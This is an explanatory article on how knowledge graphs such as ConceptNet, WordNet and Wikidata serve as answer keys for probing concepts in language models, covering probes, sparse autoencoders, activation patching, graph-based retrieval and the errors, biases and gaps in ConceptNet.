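# Knowledge graphs as ground truth for the concepts inside language models

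## What are knowledge graphs, and what does it mean to probe a model for a concept?

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as labelled links between nodes. The nodes stand for things or concepts, and each label names the relation between two of them. The term dates from at least 1972 and became common after Google announced its Knowledge Graph in 2012, as Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues recount in *Knowledge Graphs* (2020). Companies use knowledge graphs in search engines, online shops and personal assistants. Researchers who study language models treat the facts in a graph as correct and check models against them. If a graph links "dog" to "animal", for example, they can look for that fact in the text a model produces and in the numbers it computes while producing it.

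### Nodes, relations and triples

The unit of a knowledge graph is the triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object. Three facts about dogs look like this:

- (dog, IsA, animal)
- (dog, HasA, tail)
- (dog, CapableOf, bark)

The order of a triple matters, because (dog, IsA, animal) is true but (animal, IsA, dog) is false. Triples form a graph by sharing nodes. For example, (cat, IsA, animal) also ends at "animal", so a program can get from "dog" to "cat" by going up one link and down another.

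A graph holds only the facts that people or programs have put into it. Hogan and colleagues explain that when its builders lack a fact, they leave out the link. If (dog, CapableOf, swim) is missing, that may mean that dogs cannot swim or that nobody entered the fact. A test needs wrong answers as well as right ones, and a missing link doesn't show that a statement is false, so the tester has to make up wrong answers and check that they are wrong.

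Most of the work on language models uses ConceptNet, WordNet or Wikidata. ConceptNet is a graph of everyday knowledge whose nodes are words and phrases. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2017) describes a version with over 21 million links, taken from volunteers' contributions, online games, dictionaries and other databases. It has 36 core relations, including the three used above, and usually has a single node for a word with several meanings, such as "lead".

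WordNet is a database of English words that groups them into sets of synonyms, with one set for each sense. Its main links connect a sense to a more general one, called its hypernym ("dog" to "animal"), or to a more specific one, called its hyponym ("dog" to "beagle").

Wikidata is a graph that volunteers build and edit. Its nodes are entities such as people, places and works, each with its own identifier. A typical triple is (France, capital, Paris).

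These differences limit what a test can show. Testing whether a model knows who wrote which books in Wikidata gives evidence about its memory for named individuals, but little about its concept of a dog. WordNet is a good answer key for whether a dog is an animal, but it has no relation for what a dog can do, so a question about barking needs a graph like ConceptNet.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

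A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes training as predicting the next token in a text, comparing the prediction with the actual next token, and adjusting the model to make that token more probable.

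A language model passes its input through a stack of layers to make a prediction. The smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019, has 12 layers, and Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, has 32. Each layer takes in the vectors and outputs new ones, mixing in information from other tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Because of this mixing, "dog" has a different hidden state in "the dog barked" than in "she ate a hot dog".

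This procedure doesn't label anything as an "animal", and the individual numbers in a hidden state usually have no meaning a person could recognize. A researcher who wants to know whether the model has grouped dogs with other animals must therefore get the categories from a source outside the model.

### Three tools

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states while leaving the model itself unchanged. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines it as a function from the model's representation of an input at some layer to a property of interest. Suppose the property is being an animal. The graph supplies the labels: yes for "dog" and "cat", no for "hammer". A linear probe then computes

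p(animal | h) = σ(w · h + b), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a single number. Training chooses w and b to fit the labelled words, and the researcher then measures accuracy on words left out of training. In geometric terms w is a direction, and the probe measures how far the hidden state lies along it.

A probe for a relation takes a pair of words as input. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, took pairs from WordNet and put them into neutral sentences such as "The word dog relates to animal". They averaged the vectors of all the tokens in each sentence and trained a linear probe to choose among synonym, antonym, hypernym, hyponym and no relation.

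One reason to use a linear probe is that a more powerful classifier can memorise the answers, in which case its score reflects the classifier more than the model. Belinkov describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who also trained probes on randomly assigned labels, which a probe can learn only by memorising. The gap between scores on real and random labels tended to be wide for linear probes and narrow for non-linear ones. A high score from a linear probe is therefore better evidence about the hidden states than a high score from a non-linear one, though a low score may only mean that the information is there in a form a linear probe can't extract.

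A probe can find only what its labels name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works without labels. It is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, where a feature is a direction in the model's activations that researchers take to stand for something. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives a standard form for the encoder, which turns the hidden state h into a much longer list of coefficients z:

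z = f(W h + a)

Here W is a matrix of weights, a is a list of constants and f is a simple function applied to each entry. A decoder then rebuilds the hidden state as ĥ = D z + b, where each column of D is one feature's direction. In the common version that Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) set out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, training minimises the average of

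‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Ω(z)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, Ω(z) penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Ideally, one entry of z is large when the text is about dogs and zero otherwise. Training doesn't label the feature, so someone has to work out what it stands for by looking at the texts that activate it or comparing it with a graph.

A zero activation is also weaker evidence than it looks that a concept is absent. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a specialised feature can absorb a broader one. A "dog" feature might carry the fact that a dog is an animal while the "animal" feature stays at zero. This is a serious problem for anyone checking IsA triples.

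Activation patching changes a model's activations during a computation instead of only reading them. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) focus on the version that overwrites some activations with ones saved from a run on a different input, to see how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three runs. In the first two, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum sentence but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the change.

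A researcher could test the dog example the same way, by saving the hidden state of "dog" from "A dog is a kind of", inserting it in place of "hammer" in "A hammer is a kind of", and checking whether "animal" becomes more likely than "tool". Patching can also mean removing something, as when researchers set an SAE feature to zero. If the output doesn't change, the feature may still have contributed to the original output, because a model can hold the same information in more than one place.

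### Answering, carrying and using

Someone who reports that a model "has the concept" of a dog may mean any of three things:

- The model answers correctly: asked whether a dog is an animal, it replies yes.
- Its activations carry the information: a probe can recover "animal" from the hidden state of "dog".
- It uses the information: what it goes on to write depends on that part of the hidden state.

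People easily confuse these with one another, but the evidence for each is different. Correct answers alone don't show what is happening inside the model. A model may complete "A dog is an" with "animal" because the two words often appear together in its training text, and Diera and Scherp cite earlier work that attributed much of models' apparent success on such relations to memorised words.

Wrong answers do not settle the matter either. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, put about 1,700 questions built from Wikidata triples to three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a performer's record label or a book's author. For each question the researchers collected many candidate answers and defined knowledge as the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

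K = (number of pairs ranked correctly) / (number of pairs)

They computed K from the probabilities that the model gives to its own words, and again from a linear probe on its hidden states. The probe scored higher in every model, by a relative 40% on average, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts. The researchers had trained the probe on separate questions, so it could not have memorised the test answers. At least for these facts, the hidden states contained more information than the model's answers showed.

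A good probe score most often misleads when people take it to show that a model uses the information it carries. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested a linear method on hierarchies in several subject areas, and the method recovered a concept's parent with an accuracy of roughly 0.5 to 0.9 across four models. In one of them, Qwen3 14B, accuracy was often reasonable even though the directions the method found barely affected the model's word predictions.

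Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this in the middle layers of image models that count objects, where changing the activations flips the answer although probes recover little of the count. In the final layer, a probe reads the count accurately, but changing the activations no longer affects the answer.

Showing that a model uses a concept requires an intervention, and it matters where researchers measure the effect. Diera and Scherp edited SAE features and recorded how their probe's output changed. They say explicitly that this does not show an effect on the words the model predicts. Even a change in the model's output is not quite enough to show use. Lamsiyah and colleagues stress that such a change shows what the edit does, and that explaining the model's computation without the edit takes further evidence.

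### Two senses of "grounding"

In machine learning, "ground truth" means the labels that a test counts as correct. Grounding a model's concepts in a knowledge graph means matching the model's internal vectors to the graph's labels. For example, a direction in the hidden states counts as "animal" because it separates the words that WordNet places under "animal" from the rest.

Philosophers and cognitive scientists often use "grounding" for a harder problem, which is how a symbol comes to be about a thing in the world at all. Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem in 1990 and illustrated it with a thought experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière retell. Someone who knows no other language tries to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, but each entry leads only to more Chinese words. Harnad proposed connecting symbols to sensory input.

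Like a dictionary, a graph of words connects each word only to other words. The links from "dog" lead to "animal", "tail" and "bark", and from those to more words. Even if a model matched every triple in ConceptNet, we still wouldn't know what connects its vectors to actual dogs.

Researchers disagree about whether perception is the right remedy. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five notions of grounding, including relational grounding, which ties words to other words, and sensorimotor grounding, which ties them to perception and movement. They argue that the central problem is reference to the world, that perception alone does not solve it, and that some models trained only on text may solve it. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) suggests this might happen because people's use of words to refer to things leaves traces in how the words relate to one another, and models can pick up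 these traces in training. If that is right, a match with a graph could be indirect evidence that a model's words refer to the world, although the test itself only compares words with other words.

### Why researchers want such tests

Gekhman and colleagues note that if a model stores facts it fails to express, better methods might bring them out and make the model more reliable. Stored information that never appeared in testing could also come out later and reveal something sensitive, which is a safety concern.

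Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have a more ambitious reason to look for concepts inside models. People state their intentions in human concepts, and a model may divide up the world differently. *How Do Selection Theorems Relate To Interpretability?*, a post on the forum LessWrong published by July 2022, starts from the hypothesis that many kinds of learning system arrive at roughly the same internal summaries of the world. If researchers could locate those shared concepts inside a trained system and knew what each corresponded to, they might be able to direct the system at particular things in the world. The post aims to make this possible through theorems about which internal structures training favours.

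A reader objected that this requires a description of the environment's structure to begin with. The post's author agreed, and said that one would need a whole theory of which structures are there and how to represent them. Another commenter, who was working on a related project, suggested that useful experiments could start before such a theory exists if researchers accepted a stand-in for human concepts. ConceptNet would be a crude stand-in, and people's judgements of how similar things look would be a less crude one.

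The suggestion is sensible, though "crude" is a fair description. In the same discussion, the post's author argued that, for alignment, most of the value of an interpretability method lies in a guarantee that it has missed nothing. A knowledge graph cannot give that guarantee, because it covers only the concepts its builders wrote down. A method could score perfectly on dogs, tails and barking and still miss a concept that the model has learned but the graph doesn't include.

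## How does this differ from giving the model a graph to read?

Most people who connect a knowledge graph to a language model want the model to give better answers, so they look up facts in the graph and add them to the prompt. This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and it depends on what the model can do with facts it has just received. A probing study may use the same graph as an answer key, but it usually tests what the model learned in training.

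### Answering with a graph in the prompt

Suppose someone asks which party has a majority in the country that contains Canberra. A simple graph-based RAG system works in four steps:

1. It links the question to the graph by matching "Canberra" to a node.
2. It fetches triples near that node, such as (Canberra, country, Australia) and (Australia, prime minister, Anthony Albanese).
3. It turns the triples into text, for example "Canberra country Australia".
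4. It puts this text in the prompt along with the question, and the model writes an answer.

Systems fetch the triples in very different ways. In *Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the model guides the search. From all the relations linked to "Canberra", the model picks the three that look most useful. The program follows those links, and the model picks the most promising nodes at the other end and judges whether it has enough to answer. If not, the search goes one link further, up to three links. On WebQSP, a set of questions based on an older graph called Freebase, GPT-4 got 82.6% right this way, against 67.3% when it reasoned step by step without a graph.

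The Canberra question is their paper's example of a missing link. The graph has no "majority party" link for Australia, so a plain lookup fails. Their system found the prime minister, Albanese, in the graph, and the model supplied his party from its own memory.

That is risky because a model may invent the missing fact. *Explore-over-Graph* (El Khatib and Difallah, 2026) fills the gap from the graph instead. The system works out which relations a node of a given type usually has, and uses vectors learned from the graph to propose plausible nodes for the missing end of a relation. The language model then chooses among these nodes and reasons from them. On incomplete graphs, this did better than comparable methods that were also not trained on the task.

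GraphRAG, a Microsoft system described in *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024), builds its own graph from a collection of documents. A language model reads the documents in chunks and extracts entities and relationships, such as one company owning another. An algorithm divides the graph into clusters of closely connected entities, and the model writes a summary of each cluster. To answer a broad question, such as what the main themes of the documents are, the model drafts a partial answer from each batch of summaries and merges the most helpful drafts. A graph made this way would be a poor answer key for a probe, because a language model wrote it and the model under test might make the same mistakes.

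### The same triple in a probing study

In a probing study, the investigator gives the model an ordinary sentence, such as "She moved to Canberra last year", rather than the triple (Canberra, country, Australia), and saves the hidden state of "Canberra". They do the same for many other cities and use Wikidata to label each hidden state with a country, such as Australia for Sydney and Perth or France for Lyon. They train a linear probe on these labels, then test it on Canberra and other cities left out of training. If the probe reliably picks the right country, the hidden states must carry that information, since neither the sentences nor the probe's training linked those cities to their countries.

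A missing link matters less here. If Wikidata had no country for Canberra, the investigator would have one fewer test item. But if they ignored the open-world assumption and counted the missing fact as false, a probe's correct answer could be marked wrong.

| | Graph-based RAG | Probing study |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads the graph | The model, as text in its prompt | The investigator, as labels |
| When | Before each answer | When training and scoring the probe |
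| What a missing link does | It can leave the answer out of the prompt, so the system must guess, rely on the model's memory or fail | It removes a test item, or creates a wrong label if the investigator treats it as false |
| What counts as success | A correct answer | Correct predictions for items left out of the probe's training |
| What we learn about the model | How well it answers with these facts available | What information its hidden states carry |

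### Why a correct answer says little about the weights

A RAG system that answers "Australia" may have taken the word from the prompt or from the model's training. Sun and colleagues found that, of their system's correct answers on three question sets, roughly 20% relied only on what the model had learned in training. Another 7% or so combined that knowledge with facts from the graph.

Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, separated what models read in a graph from what they already knew by giving them the wrong graph. The experiment gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 125 questions based on Wikidata, with about 50 triples per question. The score was F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer, from 0 to 1. When the models had the right triples and could also use their own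 knowledge, they averaged 0.627. With triples taken from a different question, they averaged 0.231, scoring 0.551 where they could already answer without a graph and 0.006 where they could not. Almost all the answers that were still correct therefore came from memory. When the models had the right triples, a correct answer did not show whether it came from the graph or from memory.

One remedy is to ask the questions again without the graph, but the scores then depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Many RAG prompts tell the model to use only the facts provided. With that instruction and no facts, the models scored 0.035, compared with 0.299 when they were free to use their own knowledge. The low score mostly shows that the models followed the instruction.

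An early comparison by Canedo gave the strict instruction only to the models that had a graph, and it seemed to show that graphs made answers worse on questions that need three or four links. Canedo retracted the finding after a rerun that gave the same instruction to models with and without a graph. In the rerun, the graph helped on three-link questions and had no clear effect on four-link ones.

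Removing the answer from the retrieved triples doesn't fully separate the sources either. *Prompting Large Language Models with Partial Knowledge for Answering Questions* (2025) tested triples from the path to an answer after removing the part that contained the answer. The remaining triples could still "awaken" knowledge the model already had.

Standard question sets make a RAG score harder still to interpret. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, point out that many of the questions can be answered from a single triple in the graph, so a high score may reflect lookup more than reasoning. *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* (2026) adds that scores can be too high because models memorised the same facts in training. Removing links to see how far the score falls doesn't isolate the effect of the lost evidence, because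 the fall also depends on how the system responds to the loss and how the researchers score the answers (*MissDiag*, 2026).

### Why triples in the prompt spoil a probe

If the prompt contains "Canberra country Australia", the hidden state of a later "Canberra" may carry "Australia" only because it has mixed in information from those earlier tokens. The probe would then recover what the investigator put in the prompt.

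Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, showed how far a prompt can rearrange hidden states. They placed common words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" on an invented grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B long sequences made by stepping at random from one word to a neighbouring one. To see whether the hidden states came to match the grid, they computed

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

where the sum runs over all pairs of words, A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and h_i is the average hidden state of word i. E is small when neighbours have similar hidden states. It fell as the sequence grew longer, and it reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at predicting a valid next word.

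In another test the researchers put the words on a ring. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as expected of two fruits, but by layer 26 they were almost opposite each other, as on the ring. An investigator who compared layer 26 with WordNet might conclude that the model barely connects the two. The new arrangement doesn't always replace the original meanings, though. When Park and colleagues shuffled the days of the week, the two main directions of variation kept the normal order and the next two held the invented one, so a probe on those hidden states could pick up either.

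Information from the prompt can also affect what a model writes. In *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues had a model follow sequences from two competing graphs. Patching activations in late layers almost completely transferred its preference for one graph over the other. But *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models often can't use such structure flexibly, even when it is visible in their hidden states. A good probe score could therefore reflect structure that the model didn't learn in training and can't do much with.

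Keeping the graph's facts out of the prompt is safest. An investigator who suspects that the probe is picking up facts from the prompt can insert a false triple there, such as "Canberra country Peru", and see whether the probe's output changes to Peru.

### Graphs trained into a model or attached to it

Researchers can also build a graph into the model, so that no triples need to appear in the prompt. *From Found to Designed* (Shani, 2026) maps where the graph can enter, including the training objective and the architecture. Several experiments suggest that the resulting improvements don't always come from facts the model has absorbed.

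*What Has Been Enhanced in my Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model?* (Hou, Fu and Sachan, 2022) examines two models that use Wikidata. ERNIE adds vectors for Wikidata entities to the hidden states of BERT, an early language model. K-Adapter leaves a similar model, RoBERTa, unchanged and trains three extra layers on sentences matched to triples.

The researchers trained a small network to reproduce the enhanced model's vector for each entity from the original model's vectors for that entity and its neighbours in the graph. The network gives each neighbour a weight, and they counted a triple as absorbed if its weight was above 0.1. By this measure, both models absorbed less than 30% of the triples. K-Adapter absorbed about 11% of place-of-birth triples and under 0.01% of date-of-birth triples. Seeing a triple in more sentences made no difference (correlation −0.0055).

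The threshold of 0.1 is a rule of thumb, and the method ignores which relation a link stands for. It also measures change, so it could miss facts that the original model already held. Still, Hou and colleagues ran a convincing check by retraining K-Adapter on only the 10% of its text that matched absorbed triples. The retrained model did about as well as before on two entity classification tests. *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (2023) supports the same conclusion. It replaced the knowledge matched to each text with random knowledge, and the matched knowledge did no better across 12 datasets.

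In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) studied modules that read part of ConceptNet alongside BERT. They trained each model with the original graph, froze the model, and then corrupted every link in the graph. The table shows the percentage accuracy of one of these models, MHGRN, on two sets of everyday questions.

| Graph or module output | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
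|---|---|---|
| No graph | 53.4 | 62.0 |
| Original ConceptNet | 57.2 | 68.0 |
| Relations swapped at random | 53.4 | 67.3 |
| All but ten links deleted | 51.0 | 67.6 |
| Relations replaced by a trained program | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| Module's output replaced by zeros | 54.0 | 66.4 |

On OpenBookQA, the model kept nearly all of its gain with only ten links left in the graph, and most of it when zeros replaced the module's output, so most of the gain did not come from facts in ConceptNet.

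On CommonsenseQA, whose questions come from ConceptNet, simple corruptions of the graph eliminated the gain, so the graph's content mattered. Only the trained program preserved part of the gain, a little over half. It was rewarded for preserving accuracy and chose from replacements that made the triples implausible, such as turning (print, Antonym, handwritten) into (print, NotDesires, handwritten). Raman and colleagues conclude that these models don't use a graph as a person would. The OpenBookQA results support that conclusion better than the CommonsenseQA results do.

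Those models are small and old by current standards, and newer work is more encouraging. *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory* (2026) turns a graph into a bank of small sets of extra weights, one for each entity and its neighbours, and adds the relevant ones to a frozen model. It tests whether the extra weights store facts or only help the model use text in the prompt. The model could still recall the facts without that text. Choosing which sets of weights to combine for a given question remains unsolved.

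### What each practice can do for the other

RAG systems can help correct the graph used as an answer key. Sun and colleagues' system keeps the path behind each answer, so they could trace a wrong answer about a baseball team's spring training stadium to a triple with an outdated name for the stadium. A probing study that used the same triple as a label would have marked a model wrong for knowing the current name. Methods that propose missing links could also flag statements that are probably true before a tester uses them as false examples.

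Probes could help a RAG system decide when to look something up. Gekhman and colleagues found that a model's hidden states can favour the right answer even when the model fails to write it, so a probe might show that the model already holds a fact. A probe might also help catch bad retrievals, since Canedo found that models don't signal when the triples they receive are wrong. The probe would have to run on the question alone, before the system adds any triples, because otherwise it might only detect the facts in those triples.

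## How good a ground truth is ConceptNet?

A study that takes its labels from ConceptNet inherits ConceptNet's mistakes. People who checked a sample of its everyday facts rejected about one in thirteen. Missing links and ambiguous words cause further errors. ConceptNet is still a good source of test questions, but someone has to check the answers.

### From volunteers' sentences to a merged graph

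ConceptNet grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, a project that began at the MIT Media Lab in 1999, according to ConceptNet's *An open, multilingual knowledge graph*. More than 15,000 volunteers typed in over a million English statements, such as "A coat is used for keeping warm". At first they wrote free sentences, and later they filled in templates. A program matched each sentence to a pattern and stored it as a link, so the sentence about the coat became (coat, UsedFor, keeping warm). An early version held 1.6 million links, but Liu and Singh (2004) note that about 1.25 million of them were only generic connections between ideas.

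The developers later merged in other sources. Version 5.5 has over 8 million nodes and 21 million links, 18.1 million of which come from Wiktionary, a volunteer-written dictionary. The other sources include WordNet, a Japanese dictionary, and parts of OpenCyc and DBpedia. Speer and colleagues credit the volunteers and the online games with much of the graph's character, including links like (wheel, PartOf, car).

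ConceptNet contains less everyday knowledge than its size suggests. Version 5.7 has about 34 million triples, according to PyKEEN, a software library for machine learning on graphs. Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020), in *(COMET-)ATOMIC 2020*, found that only 3.4 million of that version's triples join two English terms, and that 90% of these concern categories or vocabulary. That leaves about 340,000 for all other knowledge, such as what dogs can do.

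The table sorts the core relations that Speer and colleagues list.

| Subject | Relations |
|---|---|
| Categories and definitions | IsA, InstanceOf, DefinedAs, MannerOf |
| Parts, materials and properties | PartOf, HasA, MadeOf, HasProperty |
| Places | AtLocation, LocatedNear |
| Uses, abilities and origins | UsedFor, CapableOf, ReceivesAction, CreatedBy |
| Events and causes | Causes, Entails, HasPrerequisite, HasFirstSubevent, HasLastSubevent, ObstructedBy |
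| Wants and goals | Desires, CausesDesire, MotivatedByGoal |
| Vocabulary | Synonym, Antonym, FormOf, DerivedFrom, EtymologicallyRelatedTo, HasContext, SenseOf |
| Likeness and association | RelatedTo, SimilarTo, DistinctFrom, SymbolOf |
| Links to other databases | ExternalURL |

RelatedTo is the loosest of these relations. ConceptNet's documentation defines it as a positive relationship whose type can't be determined from the data, so a probe trained on it tests for little more than a shared topic.

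The BERT ConceptNet dataset is unrelated to the ConceptNet graph, despite its name. Its concepts are groups of words that researchers found in the hidden states of BERT.

### One link and its weight

A link in ConceptNet holds more than a triple. ConceptNet's website shows these details for one of them:

- Start: leather
- Relation: IsA
- End: a material
- Weight: 4.9
- Source: seven contributors to Open Mind Common Sense

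Each node also has an address made from its language and its text, such as /c/en/leather for the English word.

A link's weight is the sum of the weights from each source, which the developers set ad hoc, according to Robyn Speer, one of the developers. It is therefore not a probability or a count of votes. Speer had first told Quan Liu, who asked about the weight on the project's forum in 2015, that a link gains weight when several people or sources support it. Another user, Dimitris Diochnos, looked through the code in 2018 and found default weights of 1 for OpenCyc, 1 or 2 for WordNet, and 0.25 or 1 for Wiktionary. Weights from Verbosity, one of the games, ran from 0.1 to 15.4.

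A link can have a fairly high weight and still be wrong. The website gives (Hongkong, IsA, in china) a weight of 2.0, although "in China" is a location, not a kind of thing. A link from "one instance of a vessel" to "a ship" also has a weight of 2.0, but it is backwards, since a ship is a kind of vessel. These links come from the same contributor, so they don't show how common such errors are.

### The state of the graph in 2026

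The latest release is version 5.8, from May 2020. It included newer French and German dictionary entries, but according to the release notes, the developers could not update the English ones because Wiktionary had changed its formatting. In April 2021, Speer (2021) announced a departure from Luminoso, the company where ConceptNet had been developed, and wrote that "ConceptNet will continue" at a new address. In April 2026, a copy of the website at MIT still served version 5.8.

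A graph that doesn't change lets different studies test against exactly the same data. But researchers can't use it to confirm anything a model has learned about newer things or newer uses of a word.

### Wrong links

ConceptNet's developers warn that the volunteers' sentences are "not necessarily true, useful, or appropriate", in a note reproduced on Hugging Face. To measure how often its links are wrong, Hwang and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge each of 3,000 random triples from a subset of ConceptNet that covers everyday knowledge. By majority vote, the workers accepted 88.6%, rejected 7.5% as false, far-fetched or meaningless, and gave no judgement on the remaining 3.9%.

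This error rate doesn't apply to the whole graph, most of which is dictionary material. It also comes from a lenient test, because the workers could accept a triple that is only sometimes true. Some relations seem to need more care than others. When Hwang and colleagues copied ConceptNet links into their own graph, they ran extra checks on CapableOf, HasProperty and MotivatedByGoal to remove invalid or prejudiced triples.

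Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, looked for prejudice in ConceptNet 5.7. They collected over 100,000 triples about 329 groups defined by origin, religion, gender or profession. They turned each triple into a sentence, hid the group's name, and ran one classifier to label the sentence's tone as positive or negative and another to label its portrayal of the group as favorable or unfavorable. The first marked 4.5% of the triples as positive or negative, and the second marked 3.4% as favorable or unfavorable. For some groups, up to 17% of the triples were marked unfavorable. The graph contained (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest) and (church, UsedFor, brain washing).

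These percentages are rough. The tone classifier found only 26% of the triples that human judges had labelled prejudiced, and nearly half of the triples it flagged were false alarms. The judges also often disagreed with each other. Still, the examples do appear in ConceptNet, and a test that used them as labels would give a model credit for associating lawyers with dishonesty.

Version 5.8 of ConceptNet removed some offensive links by filtering out definitions that Wiktionary marks as offensive. Speer explains that a dictionary can define a slur and warn readers about it, but ConceptNet kept only the link between the slur and an ordinary word, without the warning. Speer could check the filter's results only in English, and the filter does little about opinions that volunteers typed in themselves.

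Coverage is also uneven across languages. English has about 1.5 million nodes, and only 83 languages have at least 10,000. Everyday facts are especially hard to collect. Version 5.7 added 18,747 of them in Japanese, but only because a research group combined translation with crowdsourcing to collect them. Until version 5.8, the graph listed Indonesian words under the code for Malay, which mixed up words that mean different things in the two languages. If a model scores worse in Indonesian than in English, the graph could account for part of the gap.

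### Ambiguous words and loose generalisations

ConceptNet's single node for "bank" covers both a financial institution and the side of a river. Suppose a tester uses the graph to label "bank" as a financial institution, then takes the word's hidden state from "They fished from the bank". Even if the model has represented the riverbank correctly, the tester will count it as an error. Ambiguous nodes also create false paths, such as one from "loan" to "river" through "bank".

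Speer and colleagues chose this design because it makes terms easy to match with ordinary text, which is ambiguous in the same way. Since version 5.7, ConceptNet has recorded the sense of a word when a link's source provides it. For example, one node stands for the noun "sense" in WordNet's topic area of communication. But much of the graph is still ambiguous because the volunteers wrote ordinary sentences with no sense labels.

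Many links are also generalisations. Speer and colleagues give the example that a net is used for catching fish, which isn't true of a tennis net. The triple has no word like "all", "most" or "some", so it supports the question "Are nets used for catching fish?" but not "Is every net used for catching fish?" A tester who uses the triple to grade the second question will mark the correct answer, "no", as wrong.

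### When a missing link becomes a wrong label

Many tests need pairs of unrelated words, and the easiest way to get them is to pick pairs with no link in ConceptNet. Some of those pairs may still be related, because under the open-world assumption a missing link doesn't mean there is no relation.

Suppose a tester picks 1,000 linked pairs, all of them related, and 1,000 unlinked pairs. Suppose also that 50 of the unlinked pairs (5%) are related, but nobody entered the links. A perfect probe will call those 50 pairs related, and the tester will count them as mistakes.

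| Probe | Linked pairs marked correct | Unlinked pairs marked correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right about the world | 1,000 | 950 | 97.5% |
| Reproduces the graph, gaps included | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |

The perfect probe appears to err on 5% of the unlinked pairs, and it scores lower than a probe that has learned the graph's gaps. For an imperfect probe, the measured accuracy on unlinked pairs is

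A = (1 − ε) s + ε (1 − r)

where ε is the share of unlinked pairs that are in fact related, s is the share of truly unrelated pairs that the probe rejects, and r is the share of truly related pairs in the unlinked set that it accepts. If s and r are both 90% and ε is 5%, A is 86%.

Missing links lower a probe's measured precision more when unlinked pairs greatly outnumber linked ones, as they do in any large graph. If a graph has 1,000 linked pairs and 100,000 unlinked ones, and 5% of the unlinked pairs are in fact related, a perfect probe would classify 6,000 pairs as related. Only 1,000 of those would be linked in the graph, so the probe's precision, the share of its positive answers that match a link, would be 17%.

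The true value of ε depends on how the tester picks the pairs. Two words chosen at random, such as "trombone" and "lettuce", are rarely related, but a probe can reject them just by detecting that their topics differ. Pairs of words from the same topic make a harder test, but they are more likely to have relations that are missing from ConceptNet.

Wrong links lower the score further. Hwang and colleagues found that 7.5% of the links in their sample were wrong. At that rate, a perfect probe would be marked correct on 925 of the linked pairs and 950 of the unlinked ones, for a score of 93.75%. A probe that scores higher than this has learned some of the graph's errors.

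ConceptNet contains some negative facts, but its older documentation lists data for only four negative relations: NotDesires, NotUsedFor, NotCapableOf and NotHasProperty. These can supply some wrong answers about what things do, but none about what things are, because the graph has no data for NotIsA.

### A comparison with what people associate

In a word-association task, people see a word and give the first words that come to mind, such as "happy" for "smile". *Word Associations as a Source of Commonsense Knowledge* (Chunhua Liu, 2024) compares ConceptNet with a large network of such answers. The two differed systematically, but adding either to language models improved the models' results on everyday reasoning tasks.

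A tester could use the associations to look for gaps in ConceptNet. If many people answer "happy" to "smile" and ConceptNet doesn't link the words, the pair shouldn't be used as an example of unrelated words. Associations can't replace the graph, though, because they don't specify how the words are related. Someone may connect "smile" with "happy" because happiness causes smiles or because a smile is a sign of happiness. Liu therefore also collected people's explanations of their associations.

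### Three ways to repair the key

The simplest fix is to drop links with low weights. In a pilot check, Hwang and colleagues found that links with a weight of 0.5 or less were unreliable. But a higher cutoff affects the sources unequally. A cutoff just above 1 would remove an OpenCyc link with only its default weight, but keep WordNet links, whose default is 2, and the faulty Hong Kong link.

Simple rules for cleaning text also miss errors. *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval* (2024) removes duplicates, articles at the start of a phrase, and phrases of more than three words, but these rules would keep "in china".

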